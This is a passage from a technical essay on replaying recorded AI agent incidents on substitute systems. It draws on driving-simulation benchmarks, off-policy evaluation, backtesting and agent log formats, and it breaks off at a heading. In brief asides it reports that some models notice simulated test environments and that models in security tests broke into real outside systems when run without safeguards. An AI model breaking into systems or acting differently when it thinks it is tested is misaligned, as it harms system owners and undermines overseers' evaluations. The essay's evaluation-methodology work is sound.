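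Scanlon and colleagues republished the study through SAE, an engineering society, in April 2026. The figures are the same, so the republished version adds no evidence about Waymo's current software.

NIEON follows Waymo's own driving until a conflict begins, then takes over. In one crash, the original human driver had been going just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software drove at the limit. NIEON started at the higher speed, so its injury risk was slightly higher than that of the human it was meant to improve on. The comparison therefore measures how well the software reacts, but not whether a careful human would have been driving that fast.

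In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had come out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. Police recorded no injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

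If the modeled human inherited the taxi's speed, as NIEON did in the Chandler study, this comparison assumes that an attentive person would also have been driving 17 mph outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's investigation covers the choice of speed, which such a model leaves out. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the agency planned to examine how the taxi was meant to behave near schools at these times, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

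This kind of reference driver depends on the system under test, so changing the system can also change the benchmark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a software release that braked earlier than the previous one and had more simulated collisions. The difference shrank to one extra collision when measured against the reference driver, because the earlier braking also changed when the reference driver began its evasive maneuver.

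### Running the same scenes on several systems

Most studies that build tests from crash reports run them on one system. *SoVAR* (2024), for example, tested only Apollo, Baidu's driving system. *Text2Scenario* (2025) ran 368 scenarios on four systems in CARLA. A language model generated the scenarios as OpenSCENARIO files from 92 written descriptions. Only 23 of these were NHTSA descriptions of situations that lead to crashes. China's new-car safety program supplied 17, and testing experts wrote the other 52.

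| System | Collisions | Broken traffic rules | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 11 | 37 | 19 |
| Apollo | 23 | 31 | 49 |
| Interfuser | 49 | 76 | 60 |
| Dora-RS | 67 | 61 | 50 |

Dora-RS collided in up to 18% of the scenarios and Autoware in about 3%. Some failures point to specific weaknesses. Apollo hit a motorcycle it had failed to recognize at dusk, and Dora-RS, which relies on cameras alone, hit the opening door of a parked car.

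However, Apollo's figures may understate how well it drives, because the software linking it to CARLA sometimes loses its connection, which can cause delays and collisions. This may explain why Apollo ran out of time so often, and perhaps some of its 23 collisions. The experiment tested Apollo together with that software, much as a replay of an agent tests a model together with its harness.

Most comparisons of rival companies' products involve driver assistance systems, which a human must supervise. Outside testers can obtain the cars and don't need access to the software. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the Chinese car website Dongchedi put 36 cars through 15 typical accident scenarios using mannequins and mock vehicles. Two Tesla models passed five of the six highway tests, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving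 test* (2025). In one city test, Electrek reported, 11 cars hit child mannequins, while some others slowed down before the mannequins moved into their path.

Dongchedi ran 183 highway tests of these rebuilt scenarios, an average of less than one run per car per scenario, so a car's pass or fail may be partly due to chance. The European car-safety body Euro NCAP also grades competing assistance systems. In *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, it rated Tesla's Autopilot less favorably than several rivals.

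Researchers have compared fully driverless taxi companies by their crash rates on real roads. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) mentions a 2024 comparison of Waymo and its then rival Cruise in San Francisco. Such a comparison doesn't require access to the companies' software, but running both drivers through the same reconstructed crash would.

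### When a company tests its own driver

In the Chandler studies, Waymo employees tested Waymo's software in Waymo's simulator. A company in that position could choose reconstructions that favor its product, and the stopping-distance example shows that a difference of a few meters might be enough to change the result.

Scanlon and colleagues took several steps to guard against this. They began with every fatal crash in the city over ten years, so they could not pick the easy ones. The engineers at the outside firm did not know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them. Where the timing of a yellow light was unknown, the researchers tried every plausible timing in half-second steps and kept the worst result. In the 2022 study, they also gave every part of the software a longer processing delay than normal.

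That is a good answer to the charge that Waymo picked favorable reconstructions, but the company still made important choices afterward. Its researchers decided which drivers to exclude and developed the method for timing the software's arrival. They acknowledge that there is no agreed best practice for this timing. The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the software's view or its escape route.

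These choices matter most for the 12 crashes that the software avoided with an emergency maneuver, since Scanlon and colleagues say some intersection crashes were close calls. The 20 that it avoided without one are probably less sensitive to small errors. The researchers could have checked this by running each crash over a range of speeds and distances, but they left that for future work. Independent researchers cannot easily run this check without Waymo's software and simulator.

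Waymo's record on real roads provides a separate check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 7.1 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections, the most common type in the Chandler simulations. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall.

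This evidence is encouraging but not fully independent, because Kusano led the 7.1-million-mile study and co-wrote the Chandler papers. The driving record is also still too short to settle the question of fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that this would take more than 10 billion miles of US driving, and Waymo passed 200 million, about 2% of that, in February 2026. Reconstructed crashes are useful mainly as some evidence about these rare events in the meantime.

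Even perfect reconstructions of every human crash would miss situations that arise because software is driving. Waymo found evidence of such gaps when it reviewed 419 cases from its road tests in which a test driver took over and a simulation without the takeover ended in a collision. In each case, the software had to respond to someone else's move. Waymo's scenario database already drew on a wide range of driving data, but it had no scenarios covering 106 of these cases (25%).

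## What happens when the substitute system departs from the recording?

In Waymo's Chandler simulations, the other car kept to its path whatever the software did. That was tolerable because a crash takes only a few seconds. An agent's task can take hundreds of steps, so the substitute system has far more chances to depart from the recording.

If the substitute in the refund example correctly refunds the kettle, the shop's records will differ from those in the recording. The recorded results would then be wrong even for a request that the original also made, such as a second lookup of the account. The substitute would also act on these false results. A careful agent that reads about a refund on the coffee machine might apologize to the customer and try to reverse the refund, so the experiment would measure how the substitute handles a mistake it didn't make.

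### How quickly the recording stops applying

Suppose that two systems with the same history choose the same action with probability 0.95 at each step. The recording applies only until their first disagreement, so the probability that it still applies after n steps is 0.95ⁿ. That is about 36% after 20 steps and 8% after 50. More than half of runs would depart from the recording by step 14.

This calculation assumes the same chance of agreement at every step and treats every difference as important. Many differences are harmless. For example, an agent that looks up the customer's orders twice departs from the log without changing anything in the shop. But real agents can also depart from the log much sooner than the calculation suggests.

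*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this on software bugs, using a small and a larger version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model. One model began work on each bug. Either 30% or 70% of the way through its run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the working environment and handed the task to the other model. As a control, Gonuguntla gave a second copy back to the model that had started.

When the switch came early, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% of switches to the larger model and 77% of switches to the smaller one. In the controls, the figures were 35% when the smaller model continued its own work and 6% when the larger one did. On average, 3% of the recorded steps after an early switch to the larger model came before the first difference, and 8% after an early switch to the smaller one. In an open-loop replay, nearly all the later decisions would have been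 judged in situations that never arose in the new model's own run. After late switches, 34% and 39% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference.

Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands, so two commands that do the same job count as different. The figures therefore overstate how often a departure mattered. Still, switching models changed whether the bug got fixed in five runs, and in none of the 359 controls. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own complete run on the same bug. This method missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that never happened. These results rest on only five cases because both models were weak and rarely fixed anything.

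### Reweighting the logs

Statisticians call this problem *off-policy evaluation*, which means using records of one system's decisions to estimate how well another would do. It has a good solution when each record contains a single choice.

In 2009, Yahoo's front page featured one news article from a pool of about 20. For some visitors, the software picked the article at random and logged whether they clicked. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used about 40 million of these logged events to test other selection algorithms. They went through the visits in order and checked which article the algorithm being tested would have picked. They counted the visit if that was the article the visitor had seen and discarded it otherwise.

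Throwing visits away doesn't skew the result here because the logged choice was random. With K articles, every visit has a 1/K chance of a match, whoever the visitor is and whatever the algorithm prefers, so the remaining visits are a fair sample. Li and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased, or right on average. Their estimates also came very close to the click rates Yahoo saw when it ran the same choices live. But the method wastes a lot of data, discarding about 19 of every 20 visits when there are 20 articles.

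If the log doesn't contain random choices, discarding mismatched runs can badly distort the estimate of the substitute's error rate. The refund log contains only the mistaken refund on order 4471, the coffee machine. Suppose the substitute would correctly refund the kettle in nine runs out of ten and refund the coffee machine in the other. If the experimenter drops every run whose refund call isn't in the log, only the mistaken runs remain, and the substitute's error rate appears to be 100% instead of 10%.

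Long tasks defeat this method even with random logging. With two options at each step, a random log matches a particular sequence of 20 choices about once in a million tries. *Importance weighting* wastes less because it keeps every log but counts some more than others. Let p(a|h) be the probability that the original system takes action a after history h, and q(a|h) the same probability for the substitute. A trajectory with T actions gets the weight

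w = [q(a₁|h₁) / p(a₁|h₁)] × [q(a₂|h₂) / p(a₂|h₂)] × … × [q(a_T|h_T) / p(a_T|h_T)]

If R is 1 for a trajectory that ends in a wrong refund and 0 for any other, the average of w × R over all the logs estimates the substitute's error rate. The tools and the customer respond to a given action in the same way whichever system takes it, so their probabilities cancel out and the experimenter doesn't need a simulator.

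The weights multiply across steps, which can make the estimate very noisy. Suppose that at every step the original picks each of two actions, A and B, half the time, while the substitute picks A 90% of the time and B 10%. Each A multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average weight stays at 1, but the noise depends on the average of the squared weight. That average is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64 after one step and 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000, after 20 steps. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of logs by this figure gives how many logs' worth of information remains, so 20,000 logs would hold about one log's worth.

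This happens because the original hardly ever behaves like the substitute for 20 steps in a row. About two-thirds of the substitute's runs would contain at least 18 A's, but only about one in 5,000 of the original's would. A typical log from the original, with ten of each, gets a weight of about 0.00004, while a log with 20 A's gets about 127,000. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a few rare logs that the experimenter probably doesn't have.

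Researchers have looked for ways around this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a variant that weights each reward only by the choices made before it. But Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that this doesn't always reduce the estimate's noise. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the variant's error can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ over H steps, and that a popular lower-noise version of importance weighting can also need exponentially more data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoided the long product by weighting the situations a system reaches rather than its whole sequence of choices. This is promising for systems that keep returning to similar situations,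 but a language model's history grows with each step and rarely repeats.

Weighting the logs can't supply data on an action that the original system never took. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more logs from the same system may not help, because the action can still be missing from them. This is a serious problem for language models, which can write almost anything. The original may have given almost zero probability to the exact text that the substitute produces. Few logs store these probabilities, and an incident usually leaves only one log. For example, a shop with one bad refund on record can't estimate a new agent's error rate by reweighting that record.

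### What driving tests found

Researchers working on self-driving cars have tried to avoid divergence by resetting the scene at every step. They show the *planner* (the software that chooses the car's path) a recorded moment and compare its plan with what the human driver did. Then they move on to the next recorded moment, whatever the planner chose. The planner never controls the car, so its errors can't build up. For an agent, the equivalent would be to show the substitute the recorded history up to each of the original's actions and ask what it would do next.

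*NuPlan* (2021) introduced a benchmark with this open-loop test and two closed-loop tests in which the planner controls the car. In the non-reactive closed-loop test, all other vehicles follow their recorded tracks, while in the reactive one, software drives them. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) ran several planners through 1,118 nuPlan scenes and scored each planner from 0 to 100.

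| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 |
| Recorded human driver | 100 | 80 |

The planners that best predicted the human's path drove worst. PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score of the five planners, even though it received no information about other vehicles. It extended the car's recent motion along the middle of the lane. When it controlled the car, its small errors became part of its next input, and in one scene it drifted off the road. In that scene, IDM, a simple rule-based planner more than twenty years old, drove safely but chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score.

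*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that IDM may have had an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, because similar rules controlled the other cars. This can't explain much of IDM's success, since it still scored 76 against recorded traffic. The human driver's scores better illustrate how much the surroundings matter, since the same recorded drive scored 94 among the recorded vehicles and 80 among the simulated ones, presumably because it no longer fitted the traffic around it.

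Later open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving much better because they score the consequences of a plan instead of how closely it matches a human's. In *NAVSIM* (2024), the planner makes one plan from a recorded scene, and a short simulation carries it out while the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The planners' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. In a separate set of seven planners, distance from the human's path had no significant relation to the closed-loop score.

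The two benchmarks still ranked some systems differently. SafeDrive had the best collision score on NAVSIM and ranked third there overall, but it ranked fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalizes driving too slowly. Its caution barely lowered its score on NAVSIM, where each test lasted four seconds. An agent that asks the customer one more question at every turn could also score well in a next-response replay.

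Similarity to the original system's action is an even worse measure for incidents, because that action was the mistake. An experimenter who judges a single response should ask whether it would have caused harm. NAVSIM's results suggest that such judgments can rank systems fairly well, though eight planners are a small sample and driving involves a much narrower range of actions than writing text.

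### Preparing for departures in advance

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that falls between a fixed recording and a full simulation, and needs less computation than a full simulation. The researchers prepared for likely departures before testing any planner. They built a three-dimensional model of the scene from each recorded drive and used it to generate camera images from places where the car might be four seconds later. The places were up to two meters to either side of the human driver's path and at regular distances along it. The planner makes a plan from the original scene and then from each generated one. The final score gives the most weight to the generated scenes nearest to where the first plan would have taken the car.

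Across 83 planners, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with about 70% for the best open-loop alternative. It took an average of 13 planner runs per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop test. Cao and colleagues also checked whether the generated images caused the low scores. One planner scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on generated images from the same positions, and 44.2 on generated images from the displaced positions. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar positions. In March 2026 the best entry on the test's public leaderboard still scored only 56.6 out of 100.

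The closed-loop scores in this comparison came from another simulator, so the agreement doesn't show that either test predicts driving on real roads. The idea would still apply to agents. Someone replaying the refund log could write results in advance for the most likely departures, such as a refund on order 4417, a second lookup, or a question to the customer.

### Making the surroundings react

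A full closed-loop test needs other road users that respond sensibly. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four planners through scenes rebuilt from real drives, once with vehicles that followed their recorded tracks and once with vehicles that braked when something was in the way. With recorded traffic, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, and most of these collisions weren't the planner's fault. Typically, the planner's car had slowed down or moved away from its recorded position, and a recorded vehicle drove into the back of it.

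Reactive traffic cut these blameless collisions from 195 to 9 over 656 pairs of runs. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be chance. The recorded traffic was therefore a poor guide to how often planners crash and why. It ranked the planners in the same order as reactive traffic did, although neighboring planners were too close to separate reliably. An agent replay can produce false failures in the same way when the recorded results no longer fit what the agent has done.

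Reactive traffic requires its own assumptions about how other drivers behave. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few simpler vehicles, about half of the runs changed from a collision to no collision or the reverse, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated the same test. The replacement changed both the number of vehicles and how they drove, so the cause isn't clear. *Apollo World* (2026) also reports results that varied with the simulated traffic. In dense traffic, the tested car collided in 2.1% of runs with the most cautious simulated drivers and 15.6% with the most aggressive.

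One response is to learn the traffic from data. *nuPlan-R* (2025), for instance, replaces nuPlan's rule-following vehicles with learned ones that behave more realistically and with more variety. But realistic traffic doesn't always react well. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,636 scenes in which the car leaves its recorded path and forces others to respond. Recorded traffic hit the car in 83% of them, partly because the researchers selected scenes where replay would fail. The best learned models cut the average number of vehicles at fault for hitting the car from 0.98 to 0.14 per scene.

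These models did far better when they also controlled the tested car. TrajTok then averaged 0.01 such collisions per scene, because it could coordinate everyone's movements. Its average rose to 0.14 when the car followed a path that the model hadn't chosen. A model that imitates recordings very well can therefore respond badly to an unfamiliar driver. Similarly, checking a tool simulator against logged results doesn't test how it responds to actions that the log never contained.

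When a planner that drives from camera images leaves the recorded path, the simulator also has to generate views that no camera recorded. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the same planner got different results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles. In the AETHER tests, Li and colleagues dealt with this by marking each step as trusted or untrusted. A step was trusted if the car was within two or three meters of its recorded path, depending on the planner, and within ten degrees of its recorded heading. About 78% of steps were trusted, but only 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened during trusted steps. The other at-fault collisions might have resulted from errors in the images.

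An agent replay could use similar labels. If the experimenter marks each tool result as recorded, computed by a real tool, or invented, readers can see whether the agent's harmful action came after an invented result.

### Markets that cannot react

Traders have the same problem when they test a strategy on past data, which they call *backtesting*. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A replay can add a new trader's orders to the recorded book, but the recorded traders acted without seeing them. In a live market, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, and other traders may raise their prices in response. *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model* (2025) calls backtesting inaccurate because it omits these effects. According to *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), a simulator that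 ignores the user's own effect on the market overstates profits and understates risk.

The size of the error depends on the trader's share of trading. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests a trading algorithm by filling its orders on the assumption that they don't affect anyone else's. It describes this assumption as mild when the algorithm made up 4.5% of trading, but strained at 6.9%. In some short periods the share was far higher.

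*Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) describes ABIDES, a simulated market in which background orders can respond to the tested algorithm, but uses recorded data for its own experiments.

A software agent that only reads documents doesn't change them, much as a very small trader barely moves market prices, but an agent that issues refunds changes the account it is about to look up.

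### Four ways to answer a new action

When a substitute agent makes a tool call that isn't in the log, the experimenter can run it for real, run it in a restored copy of the environment, return a recorded result, or use a tool simulator to generate a result.

Carrying out the call with live tools takes the least preparation but is the most dangerous option. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to software for replaying agent runs, warns that a replayed refund call will refund the customer's card again. Thirty replays of the refund log could therefore send thirty refunds. The software currently uses live tools by default, so a user who forgets to change the setting may pay out real money. After a network error, the guide advises checking whether the server created the replay before trying again, because a retry could start a duplicate.

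Live tools may not recreate the original situation either. A month after the incident, a lookup would show that someone had already refunded order 4471, so the substitute would no longer face two similar open orders. Live calls are reasonable for tools that only read information, if that information hasn't changed.

Returning a recorded result uses almost no resources and affects nobody. When a call matches nothing in the log, ZenML's software can stop the run, return an error to the agent, or use a fixed reply written by the user. Stopping is the least misleading option because it shows that the substitute took a path the original never took. But it leaves the outcome unknown, and excluding such runs from the count would create the false 100% error rate described earlier. Returning an error keeps the run going but may cause behavior that a working tool would never have caused.

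A recorded result can be wrong even when it comes from an identical call. Suppose the substitute refunds the kettle and then looks up the account to check. The log contains that lookup, but its result dates from before any refund. The substitute might conclude that the refund had failed and issue another one. The experimenter would then record a double refund that the replay had caused.

Restoring a snapshot avoids this. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the environment, such as the shop's order database, as it was at the branch point. The tools run normally inside the copy, so a lookup after the refund shows the refund. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) notes that a snapshot also preserves details the agent hasn't seen, which a language model would have to guess. For example, the kettle might already have a partial refund that nobody had looked up, and the refund tool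 would take it into account.

However, someone must have saved the snapshot at the right time or be able to rebuild it. Gonuguntla rebuilt each environment by starting from a clean copy and repeating every recorded command up to the branch point. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% returned the same status code as before. Coding tasks are unusually well suited to this because everything relevant is inside one sealed environment. A copy of a shop's order database, by contrast, doesn't include the outside payment company that handles its refunds. If the restored copy can still reach that company, any refunds it issues will be real, and repeating the recorded commands could also repeat earlier payments.

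A tool simulator can answer any call without carrying anything out, so it is often the only way to stand in for people and outside companies. But it guesses the results. It might report success for a refund that the real tool would have blocked, or leave the refund out when the agent later checks the account. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains how such errors build up. When a simulator writes a result token by token, one wrong token can affect the rest of the result, and the agent then bases its next action on that result. The paper's own simulator, trained on logs, generates each result as a whole. This removes the buildup within a result, but errors can still carry over from one step to the next.

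A simulator can also affect the agent's behavior in ways unrelated to the incident, since some models notice that their surroundings aren't real. OpenAI has measured how realistic simulated tool results look. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a useful check for driving that changes only the software that generates the camera images and keeps the traffic, physics and starting positions the same, so any consistent change in the driving comes from the images. Similarly, running the same agent with two different tool simulators would show how much its error rate depends on the simulator.

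These methods can be combined. For the refund log, the prefix could supply the first lookup, a restored order database with payments disconnected could handle later lookups and refunds, and a simulator could play the customer. This limits invented material to the parts that have no working copy.

ZenML's guide recommends replaying the run unchanged before replacing anything. If that replay follows a very different path or gets a different evaluation, the guide advises stopping, because the run depends on something missing from the recording. This is a good precaution but too strict for many language models. In Gonuguntla's controls, the small model departed from its own recorded commands in more than 90% of cases, even at temperature zero.

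Repeated control runs, in which nothing is changed, can separate this ordinary variation from the effect of a change. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) does this for language models playing games in which some players hide their roles. It saves each game's state at the start of each day, then replays the day with and without a change to one player's wording. All versions share the same stored responses until the first altered speech, so they can't differ by chance before then. For the refund log, the control would be to rerun the original agent. If it never refunds the coffee machine in thirty runs, either the error was rare or the rebuilt shop lacks whatever caused it.

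## What must an agent's log contain, and who may use it?

A rebuilt shop can lack the cause of an error because the log never recorded it. The six steps in the refund example are roughly what a customer-service manager would want to read, but they don't include the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, or anything it remembered from earlier conversations. Any of these could explain why the agent picked order 4471.

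### What a replay needs from the log

Suppose the shop had instructed the agent to settle refunds without follow-up questions, and the refund tool's definition required "the customer's latest order number", which was the number for the coffee machine. Someone rebuilding the case from the six steps alone would probably write a more sensible definition, and the error might then disappear on every system, including the original. If the shop tested only the new agent, it would credit that agent with an improvement that came from the new definition.

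The agent's memory can matter just as much. If the agent had saved a note the week before saying that the customer was thinking of canceling the coffee machine, the mistake would be easier to understand. In a longer task, the log also has to keep each compaction summary word for word, because the model may summarize the same history differently the next time.

The log must also record exactly when each input arrived. Suppose the customer wrote "the £40 one" a second after the agent had sent the refund call. A log without exact times could place that message before the call. The original agent would then appear to have ignored a correction, and the substitute would get a hint that the original didn't have when it sent the call.

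| Missing from the log | What can go wrong in the refund case | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or tool definitions | New wording removes the cause of the error | All four kinds of replay |
| Saved notes or compaction summaries | The substitute knows less than the original did | Next-response, fixed-input and resumed replays |
| Later inputs and their times | A correction arrives too early or not at all | Fixed-input replay |
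| State of the order database | Later lookups return false results | Resumed replay and rebuilt scenario |
| Model version and sampling settings | The original's error rate comes out wrong | Baseline rerun |
| Safety filters | A blocked refund counts as a good decision | Any comparison of two systems |

A next-response replay doesn't need a copy of the database because it stops before any tool runs. A rebuilt scenario needs the least from the log. The shop could build one from a good written description of its tools, policy and orders, much as engineers reconstruct crashes from police reports.

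The sampling settings can have a large effect on the error rate. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and the right one scores d points higher, the chance of drawing the wrong one at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(d/T)). When d is 2, that chance is about 12% at a temperature of 1 and 1.8% at 0.5. A baseline rerun at the wrong temperature could therefore misstate the original's error rate by a factor of more than six.

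Safety filters can hide a bad decision. If the substitute's harness blocks refunds above £300, the £310 refund on the coffee machine won't go through, even though the model chose the wrong order just as the original did. The shop may care only about the outcome, but an investigator comparing the models would need to know about the filter. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four security tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The models had run without the cyberattack safeguards included in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic found that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. Rerunning those incidents with the filters on would show whether the product was safe to use, but it would reveal much less about what the model would try to do.

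### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Even a complete log doesn't ensure that a hosted model will repeat its output, because sampling is random and servers may add the same numbers in a different sequence. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6. If two order numbers have almost equal scores, a difference this small can change which one ranks first and send the refund to a different order, even at temperature zero.

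Recording the random seed helps only partly. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of rules for naming the contents of AI logs, describes requests with the same seed as "more likely to return same result". It also has separate fields for the requested model and the model that replied. For instance, a request for "gpt-4" might reach the dated version "gpt-4-0613", and the provider could later point "gpt-4" to a different version.

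Sometimes the reply comes from a different model than the one requested. Inspect's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions services that route requests between models, and fallback models that answer when the first model refuses. Software can also return a saved response without calling the model, which would make repeated runs look far more consistent than they are. A careful log can reveal all of these substitutions. But sampling and arithmetic also cause variation, so the shop still needs repeated runs.

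If the provider has retired the original model, the shop can still test substitutes, but it will have no baseline to compare them with, whatever its log contains.

### What current log formats keep

Most agent logs exist for purposes other than replay, such as finding slow steps, controlling costs or training new models. Four formats show how much a log's purpose affects what it contains.

| Format | Main purpose | Messages and tool results | Tool definitions | Sampling settings | Files |
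|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Monitoring live software | Off by default | Off by default | Recommended | No |
| Inspect | Evaluating models | Yes | Yes | Yes | In optional checkpoints |
| Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) | Debugging and training | Yes | Optional | No dedicated field | No |
| Agent Data Protocol (ADP) | Training | Yes | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No |

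OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many companies use to monitor software. Its AI conventions advise against capturing instructions, messages or model outputs by default, because they are often sensitive and take up a lot of space. A default log of the refund incident would contain the model's name, the temperature, the number of tokens and the names of the two tools, but not the order number, so the correct refund and the mistaken one would look the same.

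A company can record content in the log itself, or store it in a separate system with its own access controls and log only a reference to it. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data. This is sensible, but the reference is useless for a replay if the company has already deleted the stored text.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to their new location. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release as of August 21.

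Inspect's logs come closest to a complete record. For every model call, they include the messages, the available tools, the generation settings, the output and the times. They also include tool results and any decision to approve, change or reject a tool call, which covers one kind of safety filter. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, the software by default keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that fail. An experimenter who wants the exact data sent to the provider has to turn on full logging before the run.

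Storage is a constraint because an agent like Codex resends its whole history with every call. If each of 300 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts add up to about 45 million tokens, although only 300,000 are new. Inspect now stores each repeated message only once. This change and better compression have made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller without losing anything a replay would need.

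Other ways of saving space do lose information. Inspect cuts the logged input and output of each sandbox operation to 100 lines. The tool result that the model received has its own entry, so the cut needn't damage the prompt, but an experimenter could not recreate a 500-line file from a 100-line record. The checkpoints described in Inspect's *Agent Checkpointing* are a better source for the files. They periodically save the agent's state, its event history and chosen folders in the sandbox. They don't include running tools, the contents of a program's working memory, or effects on outside services such as the shop's payment company.

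A run can also easily end up without checkpoints by accident. In its guide to Hawk, its evaluation runner, the independent testing group METR warns that checkpoints are off by default and that some setup failures produce no checkpoints and no error message. It advises users to try a short run first.

The Institute updates Inspect every few days, and recent fixes show how a log can be wrong even when nobody has deliberately left anything out. Until version 0.3.284, released on October 25, 2026, a logged input could change if the agent later edited the message, so the log could contain text the model had never received. Three days later, another release stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript. Anyone replaying an older Inspect log would benefit from checking which version produced it.

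The Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF) is a common format for the histories of different agents. Harbor, a framework for running agents on test tasks, can produce ATIF files from several companies' agents, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Harbor's guide, *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, lists "replayable data structures" among the needs the format is meant to meet, along with debugging and training. The guide covers version 1.4, while PyPI's *atif*, an independent software library published by October 2026, supports version 1.8.

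According to the code that Go (2026), the programming-language project, uses to read ATIF files, each step can include a time, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It can also include the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, which importance weighting requires. Most of these fields are optional. Temperature, safety filters and the state of files have no dedicated fields, so a company would have to put them in a free-form section that other software may ignore. Compaction summaries can also go missing. In one of Go's sample files, the step that replaces the history points to a separate file for the run that wrote the summary, so a company that shared only the main file could leave that run out.

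ADP, the fourth format, turns each agent's history into a sequence of actions and observations. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) uses it to combine 13 datasets into 1.3 million trajectories for training. Each dataset needs one converter into the format and each agent needs one out of it, so 13 datasets and three agents need 16 converters instead of 39. A replay would lose too much, because the main fields have no place for times, model versions or sampling settings, and the converters supply system prompts to suit the new agent. ADP has an open-ended section for extra details, but users would have to agree on what to put there for replay.

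Harbor has the feature closest to a replay on a rival's system. Its *Loading trajectories* explains how to start Claude Code or Codex with an ATIF history that another agent produced. Harbor converts the messages, tool calls and results into the new agent's own format. It may drop system messages, images and details specific to the original agent, and it doesn't restore files. The feature also doesn't work with a simulated user.

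In the refund case, the shop could cut the history off after step 3, load it into another agent and see which order the agent refunds. But the transfer might drop the shop's instructions, and nobody could answer as the customer if the agent asked a question. Someone would also have to adapt the shop's tools to the new agent. None of the four formats was designed mainly to replay a recorded incident on a rival system, but ATIF with Harbor is a reasonable place to start.

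Some newer formats keep less of the log. Letta's *Trajectory* (2026) introduces a compact format for agents that learn from past sessions. The format drops encrypted reasoning and, by default, shortens long tool results. It reduced a sample of Codex sessions from 3.9 million tokens to about 730,000, compared with 2.4 million in ATIF. The deleted text may not matter to an agent looking for general lessons, but a replay could depend on a single line of it.

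### Proposals for an AI flight recorder

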